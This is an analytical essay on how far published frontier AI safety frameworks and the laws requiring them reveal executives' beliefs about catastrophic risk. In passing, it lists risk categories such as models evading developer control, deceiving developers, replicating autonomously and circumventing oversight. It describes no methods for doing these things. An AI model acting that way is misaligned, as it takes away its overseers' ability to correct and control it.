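# What corporate AI safety frameworks reveal about executives' beliefs on catastrophic risk

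## What are these documents, and whose beliefs could they express?

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy for assessing and managing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The usual concerns are that someone might use a model to build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, and that developers might lose control of a system, so that it acts against their intentions and nobody can correct or stop it. Companies give these frameworks different names, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) defines them as frameworks in which developers commit in advance to safety measures that depend on a model crossing specific thresholds of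 dangerous capability.

Leaders of some large AI companies acknowledge that the technology carries risks but reject talk of doom, and they rarely go into detail in public. The framework is often the company's fullest statement on catastrophe, so people may read it as evidence of what those leaders think. The beliefs of senior people also affect how the frameworks are applied, because most frameworks leave the hardest decisions, such as whether a remaining risk is acceptable, to their judgement.

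### What a framework contains

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023 and has compared them since. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) examines the frameworks of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025 and identifies nine recurring elements. All twelve companies described safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eleven described how they would protect model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Only seven committed to testing models in a way that brings out their full abilities.

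The frameworks share a format but differ in which risks they cover. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research appear most often. At the time of METR's comparison, Meta's framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also covered harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Cohere's covered malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, most of which would not ordinarily be called catastrophic risks.

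These frameworks rely mainly on thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a technical report from the industry body of large AI developers, distinguishes two kinds, which are applied in sequence. The first, an "enabling capability threshold", marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the company deployed the model without further safeguards. The second, an "acceptable training or deployment threshold", helps determine whether training or deployment may go ahead.

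Amazon's framework gives an example of the resulting if-then rule. A model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives expert-level, interactive instruction, beyond what a person could get from internet search or other public sources, and so enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. Amazon tests for this with automated benchmarks, with specialists who try to get dangerous help from the model, and with uplift studies, which are controlled trials comparing people with and without access to the model. If a model reaches the threshold, Amazon applies safeguards and tests the model again with them in place. If the safeguards do not adequately reduce the risk, Amazon will not deploy the model until it has found ones that do.

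Amazon's rule concerns deployment, but some companies also committed to pausing development. METR counted nine frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development, including OpenAI's. When a model reaches one of OpenAI's "Critical" thresholds, such as the ability to do AI research fully autonomously, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the corresponding standard. These counts are somewhat out of date because Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development and deployment as needed if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it.

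### From one company's policy to a legal duty

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023 and keeps a public history of later versions (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, according to its own list of versions. A few days later, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), a voluntary promise to publish frameworks. Four more companies joined later.

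The signatories' deadline was the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and it prompted many new frameworks. METR had three frameworks to compare in August 2024 and twelve by the March 2025 edition of its comparison (METR, 2025). METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

Legislation followed, in a sequence that Zhang and colleagues describe. The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU code of practice) in July 2025 as one way for companies to show that they comply with binding European law. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. Since 1 January 2026, the act has required large developers to publish and follow a framework. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

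Companies responded by revising their frameworks or publishing new ones. In the change log of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft describes the February 2026 version as an update following the EU code and the two state laws. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework to satisfy SB 53. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, also titled *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European requirements, while its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. A framework from 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore look alike but have been written for quite different reasons.

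### What would count as an executive's belief

Here, a belief about catastrophic risk means a named person's private view of it. Reading the frameworks requires separating at least four parts of that view, because one can change without the others: how probable the harm is, how bad it would be, when it might come, and how much the person trusts the safeguards.

Suppose one executive thinks it 90% likely that within five years a model will be able to help a novice make a pandemic virus, but gives only a 1% chance that the company's safeguards would fail to stop a determined user. A colleague thinks it 1% likely that any model will have the ability in that time, but gives a 90% chance that safeguards would fail if one did. If both assume that somebody will try, each arrives at the same overall probability:

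0.90 × 0.01 = 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009, or 0.9%.

They disagree about almost everything that matters for policy, yet both could sign Amazon's rule without reservation, as could a third executive who is sure that no model will ever cross the threshold. The basic form of a framework is a promise that "if the model can do this, we will do that". Such a promise doesn't state how likely the "if" is, and that probability is what a reader interested in executives' beliefs most wants to know.

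Frameworks contain some material on each part. They address severity mostly in definitions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, the corresponding risks include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These numbers set the scope of two documents with different purposes, so the difference between them doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI changed their mind about how bad things could get.

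On timing, OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its systems would "soon have the capability to create meaningful risk of severe harm", a prediction that could have turned out false. Microsoft is vaguer, listing capabilities that it believes could emerge over the "short-to-medium term". Some passages also express confidence in safeguards. For the lowest of its biological and chemical weapons thresholds, Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to the whole industry, but declines to guarantee it because attackers adapt. Of the four, probability gets the least coverage. OpenAI reports that it estimates the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but gives no figures.

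### Believing a claim and acting on it

Even a framework full of numbers might not show what executives believe, because a person can adopt a claim as a premise for action without believing it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen drew this distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when one considers the matter, and nobody can simply decide to have that feeling. To accept something is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise in deciding what to do or think, which a person can choose to do. A defence lawyer, for example, may accept for the length of a trial that the client is innocent, whatever the lawyer feels.

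Michael Bratman, in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992), explained why sensible people do this. Someone planning a building project may assume the cost will come in at the top of the contractor's estimate, because running out of money halfway would be much worse than having some left over. If asked to bet on the final cost, the same person would name a lower figure. What we accept can vary with our purpose and the consequences of being wrong, whereas belief is supposed to follow the evidence and stay the same across contexts.

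Frameworks contain many examples of acceptance in this sense. OpenAI states that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Like Bratman's builder, the staff who made those decisions need not have thought the danger likely; they thought that wrongly treating a model as safe would be the worse error. A reader who took the classification as a statement of what they believed would overestimate their alarm. A reader could just as easily underestimate alarm if a company proceeded on the premise that a risk was acceptable because a competitor was about to release a similar model, while the people in charge privately considered the risk far too high.

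Acceptance still has some connection to belief. Uplift studies and security programmes cost money, and executives who regarded the subject as fantasy would have little reason to pay for them unless a law, a customer or a rival pushed them to. Where no such pressure exists, spending money on a premise is some evidence that somebody with authority takes it seriously, but poor evidence of how seriously they take it.

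### Positions that no executive holds

So far the argument has treated the company as if it had one mind. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can hold positions of its own, which need not match those of its members. They start from a problem that arises when a group votes on connected questions.

Suppose a company's chief executive, head of research and general counsel must decide what its framework will say about biological weapons. They agree that the company faces a serious risk if three things are true: a model will soon be able to help a novice make a weapon, someone will try to use it for that, and the company's safeguards would fail to stop them.

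| | A model will soon be able to help | Someone will try | Safeguards would fail | So the risk is serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Head of research | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| General counsel | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person reasons correctly and concludes that the risk is not serious, but each of the three claims wins by two votes to one. If the group adopts those claims and draws the conclusion that follows, the framework will describe the risk as serious even though none of the three people believes it is. If the group instead votes directly on whether the risk is serious, it will unanimously say no, despite having accepted every premise for the opposite conclusion.

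The same mechanism can hide executives' alarm. Suppose the chief executive fears only biological weapons, the head of research only loss of control, and the general counsel only cyberattacks. All three expect some catastrophe, but if they vote on each category separately, every category loses two to one and the framework includes none of them.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond simple majority voting. No procedure that gives all members equal weight and treats all propositions the same way can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements for every combination of consistent individual views. A group that wants a coherent policy must give something up, often agreement with its own members on some point.

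Companies are hierarchies and do not settle their policies by a vote of equals. A chief executive who personally decided every line would escape the paradox, but in practice the work is divided. List and Pettit also discuss groups in which different members settle different premises and the group combines the results. This is much closer to how a company writes a technical policy: biologists assess the biology, security staff assess the risk of theft, and lawyers decide what the statute requires. The final text may follow from all their contributions without depending on any one person's overall estimate of the danger. List and Pettit hold that a group's attitudes depend on what its members think and do, so the framework is not independent of the people behind it, but that dependence is too complicated for a reader to infer any one person's beliefs from the text.

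### Who writes and approves the text

Whose beliefs a document could express depends on who drafts and approves it, and the documents vary in how much detail they give about this. Anthropic's give the most. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that the company also briefs regularly on risk. Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports. Its subject-matter experts draft them, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve them. If a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve the report. The company intends these reports to be candid about "how we see the risks of our systems".

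OpenAI governs its two documents differently. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described its Safety Advisory Group as a cross-functional body that evaluates risk levels and safeguards and makes recommendations to leadership. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. For the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's legal function runs the update process and decides which updates are necessary. The advisory group, the general counsel, executive leadership and several other officers may propose changes. Material updates then go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", a weaker term than "approval".

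| Framework | Role in changing the text | Decision on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and the trust |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Legal function runs the process; two boards receive material updates | Refers to the Preparedness Framework for detail |
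| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Microsoft | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews | Executive Officers "or their delegates" |
| Amazon | No office named | Senior leadership |

Google DeepMind's unnamed "governance function" could be a committee of vice-presidents or the chief executive of Google; outsiders cannot tell which. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, complains in its assessment of companies, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), that frameworks sometimes lack "clear decision authority". This is a serious gap because it obscures whose beliefs the frameworks express. They are written in the first person plural, and "we believe" might refer to the board, the chief executive, or the team that drafted the paragraph. Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*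 carry no executive's name or signature. Anthropic's procedure gives the closest link between a text and an identifiable person, but proposing a policy does not show that the person wrote it, let alone believes every sentence in it.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to personally certify each annual and quarterly financial report. Each officer states that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission. An officer who wilfully certifies a report that they know to be false can face a fine of up to $5 million and up to twenty years in prison. SB 53, by contrast, places the duty to write, publish and comply with a framework on the developer, which is a company. The closest thing to a personal certificate in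 Microsoft's framework is a requirement that the Executive Officers or their delegates assess whether staff made a good-faith attempt to determine a model's capabilities and reduce its risks. This requirement applies to internal recommendations about deployment.

A Sarbanes-Oxley certificate covers what the signing officer knows about a report's contents. Attaching one to a safety framework would identify whose knowledge is being certified, but it would not make the framework a statement of anyone's probability estimates.

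### How far a document should move an estimate

All of this affects how strongly a framework counts as evidence. The standard measure of that strength is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's view of the hypothesis.

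Suppose a reader is undecided, at 50%, about whether a certain chief executive privately gives at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe. The company then publishes a framework with a threshold for biological weapons. Purely for illustration, suppose companies with worried chief executives publish such a document 95% of the time and companies with unworried ones 90% of the time, because both face similar legal and competitive pressure to do so. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so the reader should move from 50% to roughly 51%. If unworried companies published one only 20% of the time, the ratio would be 4.75 and the reader should move to about 83%.

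A framework is weaker evidence of executives' beliefs when the company would probably have published it whatever they believed, so the date of publication matters. In September 2023 no rule required Anthropic to publish a framework, and a company whose leaders dismissed the risk would probably not have bothered. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish one, so the mere existence of a framework there now has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it is about equally likely whether or not the leaders are worried. Authorship by committee also weakens the evidence, since specialists and lawyers can produce much the same text under a worried chief executive or an unworried one. A single passage may still have a much higher ratio than the document around it if an unworried company would have had no reason to include it.

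## How much of the text do the rules dictate?

The Seoul commitments, the EU code and laws in California, New York and Illinois now determine most of the topics a framework covers and some of its vocabulary. They leave nearly all the judgements to the company, and the few estimates they require go mainly to regulators.

### The Seoul commitments

In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks focused on severe risks. Each company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, explain how it chose those thresholds, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It also had to describe how it would keep risks below the thresholds, and it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could do so.

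The commitments name no risks and let each company decide what counts as severe, so Cohere was free to choose malware and discriminatory outputs. Companies could also change their approach later if they publicly explained why, and the commitments carry no penalty for breaking them.

Companies followed this outline loosely. Ten of the original sixteen appear in METR's December 2025 comparison. All ten had promised to set some kind of threshold and to be ready to stop, but only eight set capability thresholds and only six gave conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI gave conditions only for holding back deployment, and METR found no conditions for halting either development or deployment in Cohere's framework. A commitment to pause development is still somewhat informative when written after Seoul, because four companies that had made the same promise left it out. Anthropic's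 2023 commitment is more informative because no summit agreement called for one at the time.

Counts of the signatories differ because the list grew. The UK government added more on 7 February 2025, and METR counts four later signatories, for a total of twenty. METR also counts twelve companies with published frameworks, so at least eight signatories had none in December 2025. Six of those were original signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR's separate index also lists six signatories without a framework, but a count of all twenty should give at least eight.

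### The EU code

The EU code is far more prescriptive. Its safety and security chapter applies only to companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what European law calls systemic risk. These companies must assess four risks, whatever else they examine. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four as loss of control, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

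*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also requires a company to define measurable tiers for each of these risks, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond anything the company's model has reached. For other risks, a company may use a different kind of criterion if tiers don't suit, but it may not do so for these four. If the company signs, even an executive who regards loss of control as science fiction must therefore put out a document that defines a measurable level of it worse than any the company's model has shown.

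Two further requirements relate more closely to what executives believe. In its framework, a company must estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and give the assumptions behind the estimate. It must also estimate the probability and severity of harm from each risk. Honest estimates would reveal a good deal about an executive's views on timing and probability.

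The code leaves companies several ways to answer without revealing much. A timeline can be a range of dates, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts that the company produced jointly with its competitors. An estimate of risk can be a word such as "moderate", or a cell in a grid that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact. The code requires an estimate but leaves its format open, which may be why OpenAI reports that it estimates the probability of harm but publishes no figures.

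Signatories also don't have to publish most of this material in full. They give the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, an unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. Before releasing a model, they send the office a report that justifies the decision, describes the safety margin they allowed and lists the conditions under which the justification would fail. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, they commit only to publishing summarised versions of their frameworks and model reports "as necessary".

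The code also allows a signatory to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The company writes its own criteria for that decision but has to justify them to the AI Office. A limit on acceptable risk in a signatory's framework is therefore no sign of concern, but where the company sets that limit might be.

### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) requires a safety framework from companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with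 a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, act without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft, or evade the control of its developer or user.

Legislators, not executives, chose these numbers. An earlier version of the bill put the human toll at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and legislators halved that number before the bill passed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses 50. If the earlier version had become law, the framework would presumably have used 100, without anyone at OpenAI changing their mind about how bad an AI disaster could be.

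The act requires a framework to cover ten topics. Four concern the risks directly: how the company sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it reviews them before deployment, and how it manages risks from its internal use of a model, including the risk that the model circumvents oversight. The other six are outside evaluators, the security of model weights, incident response, internal governance, updates to the framework, and the use of national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

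The company must describe how it "approaches" each topic. According to the same committee analysis, the earlier draft set no particular standards and simply required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The enacted law is firmer in one respect, because a company must comply with whatever it has written. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold.

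The act also bans a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. The act exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

This gives some weight to what a company chooses to assert. If a framework described loss of control as very unlikely while the executives who approved it privately thought otherwise, the company would struggle to show good faith. But the act doesn't require a company to make such a statement. A careful lawyer can cover all ten topics with descriptions of procedure, which contain no estimate of the danger and are hard to prove false. Each additional promise also increases a company's legal risk, because it can face a penalty for breaking its own framework.

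### New York, Illinois and the position in late 2026

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act close to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment adopted that law's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

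The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk and its ten topics almost word for word. One difference that could matter to readers of frameworks is that New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe only how it approaches them. New York also gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with fifteen days in California, and requires them to file a statement identifying their owners.

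Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the version that its first chamber approved) gives the auditor access to unredacted material. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess whether the senior staff in charge of compliance have real authority. The lead auditor signs to certify the results, but no executive has to. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Such an audit could show outsiders whether a company follows its framework, but it would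 reveal little about whether executives agree with it.

| Rule | What the company must write | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Thresholds for intolerable risk; a promise not to develop or deploy beyond them | The public | Voluntary, no penalty |
| EU code | Measurable tiers for four named risks, timelines, risk estimates, reasons for going ahead | The AI Office; the public may get summaries | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
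| SB 53 | How the company approaches ten topics | The public; the state also gets confidential summaries on internal use | In force; up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | The same topics, "in detail" | As in California | Begins 1 January 2027; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois act | The same topics, plus an independent audit | As in California; the public also gets a redacted audit report | Begins 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties begin a year later |

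Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three state laws together a de facto national standard in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), since developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states. Congress could still displace them, and Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) examines a proposed federal act that would pre-empt state AI laws. California also has to decide what its own law means in practice. In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues identified open choices in *Trust but Verify* (2026), including how detailed a framework should be. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. That gap is useful to an outside reader, because a company that can choose its own standard reveals something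 by its choice.

### How a mandate weakens the evidence

Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that a company's leaders take loss of control seriously, and then finds that the company's framework includes it. Suppose also, using invented percentages, that with no rule in place, companies with believing leaders include the risk 60% of the time and companies with sceptical leaders 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 60 / 20 = 3. The reader's starting odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of about 1.29, or a probability of 56%.

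If a law required every company to cover loss of control, and the rates rose to 98% for believers and 95% for sceptics, the ratio would fall to about 1.03 and the reader's estimate would rise only from 30% to 31%. Most of this change comes from the sceptics, who usually left the risk out before the law but would nearly always include it afterwards, so including it would barely distinguish believers from sceptics.

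The same law leaves room for other evidence. Suppose it requires only a mention of loss of control, and 30% of companies with believing leaders also publish detailed tests and specific commitments on it, compared with 6% of companies with sceptical leaders.

| What the reader finds | Leaders believe | Leaders are sceptical | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control included, no rule | 60% | 20% | 3 | 56% |
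| Loss of control included, law requires it | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 31% |
| Detailed tests and commitments, law requires only a mention | 30% | 6% | 5 | 68% |

Knowing the rules therefore lets a reader ignore the required mention and look at the text around it, instead of crediting executives with the legislature's concerns.

The Seoul commitments did not make a pause commitment nearly as likely as the 98% in the example, since four of the ten original signatories that published frameworks left it out. SB 53 carries penalties, so it should make companies more likely to cover the topics it requires, but a company can cover a topic in one paragraph or in twenty pages.

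A law can also influence the text before it takes effect. Microsoft attributed its February 2026 update partly to New York's RAISE Act, which does not apply until January 2027. Companies that sell worldwide have little reason to write a framework twice if they expect a new rule, so even a rule that is not yet in force can make the text weaker evidence of what executives believe.

### Which risks came before the rules

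One way to tell whether a company included a risk out of conviction or to comply with a rule is to check whether the risk entered its framework before any rule named it. The EU code was the first to name specific risks, in July 2025, since the Seoul commitments had left the choice of risks open. But drafts of the code had circulated since November 2024, so the frameworks that companies published for the Paris summit in February 2025 are a less reliable test than those from 2023 and 2024.

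The earliest frameworks do well on this test. The three METR compared in August 2024, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had thresholds that no outside rule required. These covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself across servers and earns the money to keep running.

| Risk | Companies that covered it before July 2025 | Rules that name it now |
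|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, then most others | EU code and the three state laws |
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, then most others | EU code; the state laws cover attacks without human oversight |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Amazon | None as a separate catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control | Naver, xAI; Google DeepMind for models that deceive their developers | EU code and the three state laws |
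| Harmful manipulation | NVIDIA; OpenAI until April 2025 | EU code only |

Automated AI research is the most useful entry for studying beliefs, because it is missing from the EU code's four compulsory risks and from the three kinds of incident in SB 53. A company might include it as a route to loss of control, which both rules cover, but it could satisfy them without setting a separate threshold for automated research. Six companies set one anyway, which suggests that somebody with influence over each text thought AI systems might soon do much of the work of building their successors. It is harder to tell whether that person saw a danger or mainly an opportunity.

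Harmful manipulation shows the opposite pattern. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of its main risk categories, and the April 2025 version dropped it. Three months later the EU code made harmful manipulation a compulsory risk category, and OpenAI signed. If the subject returns in documents OpenAI writes for European regulators, that will be almost no evidence that the company's leaders have changed their minds. The deletion is stronger evidence of their views, since it was OpenAI's own decision.

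Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the code appeared. The company attributed the addition to its own research on how AI systems manipulate people, which may well be true. But as a signatory, Google would have had to assess the risk anyway, and given the timing, an outsider cannot tell whether the research or the code prompted the change.

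Naver's 2024 framework included loss of control, and xAI's February 2025 draft named it as one of two main risk categories. When METR compared frameworks that December, Meta's still covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. SB 53 took effect a few weeks later, with a definition of catastrophic risk that includes models evading control. Anything Meta publishes about loss of control after that is much weaker evidence of its leaders' beliefs than the same words would have been a year earlier.

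### Why the texts grow alike

Penalties cannot account for all the resemblance between frameworks, since much of it predates them. Two theories from sociology help to explain the rest.

Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. Her theory of legal endogeneity holds that a law's meaning comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to regulate. *Working Law* (2016) describes how this happens. Legislators pass an ambiguous rule, such as a ban on discrimination that does not specify what an employer must do. Employers respond with visible structures, including written policies, complaint procedures and compliance offices, which personnel managers and lawyers recommend to one another as protection against lawsuits. In time judges accept these structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they reduce discrimination. In 1999, Edelman,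 Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger found that personnel journals had promoted internal grievance procedures as a legal defence well before the courts treated them as one.

The sequence ran faster with AI frameworks, and legislators did much of what judges do in Edelman's account. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind invented the frameworks and used them before any law required it. California's legislature then stated in SB 53 that the major developers had already established frameworks "as an industry best practice". The law made frameworks compulsory and required each framework to describe how it incorporates industry-consensus best practices. The EU code requires a framework to be "state-of-the-art", a standard that depends heavily on what leading companies already do.

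Legally required text can still reflect what a company thinks, because some of it began as the view of people at the first few companies. When Anthropic covers a topic that SB 53 requires, it may be repeating its own earlier position, while a company that had no framework before the law may be repeating Anthropic's.

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave a broader account of such resemblance, which they called isomorphism, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983). They identified three pressures that make organisations in the same field similar. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from other organisations that a company depends on. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty about what works, which leads managers to copy a respected competitor. Normative pressure comes from professionals who share training, read the same reports and move between employers.

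All three are easy to find here. The coercion comes from state laws and the EU code. The number of published frameworks rose from three to twelve between August 2024 and March 2025, which suggests copying, since most of the newcomers faced the Paris deadline with a few published examples and no settled science to draw on. As for professional networks, Singer and colleagues' report on SB 53 credits, among others, one person who now works at the California agency that receives companies' incident reports, another now at Anthropic and an adviser now at OpenAI. The EU code's signatories have also formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently.

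Copying weakens a passage as evidence of executives' beliefs in the same way a legal duty does. A company that copies OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons would probably have done so whether or not its own leaders were worried. This is another reason to give the most weight to the company that wrote a passage first.

The companies build similar systems, run similar tests and hire from the same small pool of specialists, so their leaders may have reached similar conclusions independently. The resemblance between their frameworks could therefore reflect shared beliefs or shared templates. Differences between companies that face the same rule are better evidence of what their leaders believe.

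### The choices that remain

One such difference is whether a company signed the EU code. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories for Euronews on 1 August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter and did not list Meta.

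Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the act and the code could slow AI development in Europe and that some requirements might expose trade secrets. None of the three companies gave an estimate of catastrophic risk as a reason for its position.

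Companies also had practical reasons to sign. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines. A chief executive who thought catastrophe impossible might sign for these benefits. A company that refuses is still bound by the underlying law and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, must show its compliance by other means.

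xAI's choice is more informative than a full signature because it separates the safety chapter from everything else. If the company had disliked European regulation as such, it could have stayed out altogether, as Meta did. It accepted the chapter with the heaviest duties on catastrophic risk and rejected the two on transparency and copyright. That fits a leadership that takes the risk seriously. It fits just as well with one that had already written a framework and therefore expected the safety chapter to cost little, while the copyright chapter threatened its supply of training data.

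Meta could have signed a single chapter of the code, as xAI did. Its refusal is therefore slightly more informative than it would be if companies had to sign the whole code or none of it, but it is still weak evidence that Meta's leaders dismiss catastrophic risk. Meta had signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework that includes a promise to stop development, and Kaplan objected to the code on legal grounds.

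Mistral AI and IBM make it harder to treat signatures as a measure of concern. Both signed the Seoul commitments and the full EU code, yet METR found no published framework from either in December 2025. The code doesn't necessarily require companies to publish one. The AI Office may hold a document that outsiders haven't seen, and the code requires no framework from a company whose models don't pose systemic risk.

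Under SB 53, a company that writes more than the rules require takes on legal risk. The law bans developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can enforce any promise a company puts in its statutory framework. A company that only wanted to comply would therefore have good reason to keep the document short and procedural. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document for the regulators and kept a fuller policy alongside it. Companies may include voluntary passages for reasons other than belief, such as impressing customers, recruiting safety researchers or persuading legislators that stricter rules are unnecessary. But a company's lawyers would usually prefer to cut such passages, so their survival suggests that somebody with authority wanted them there.

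## When does a company's statement about risk carry information?

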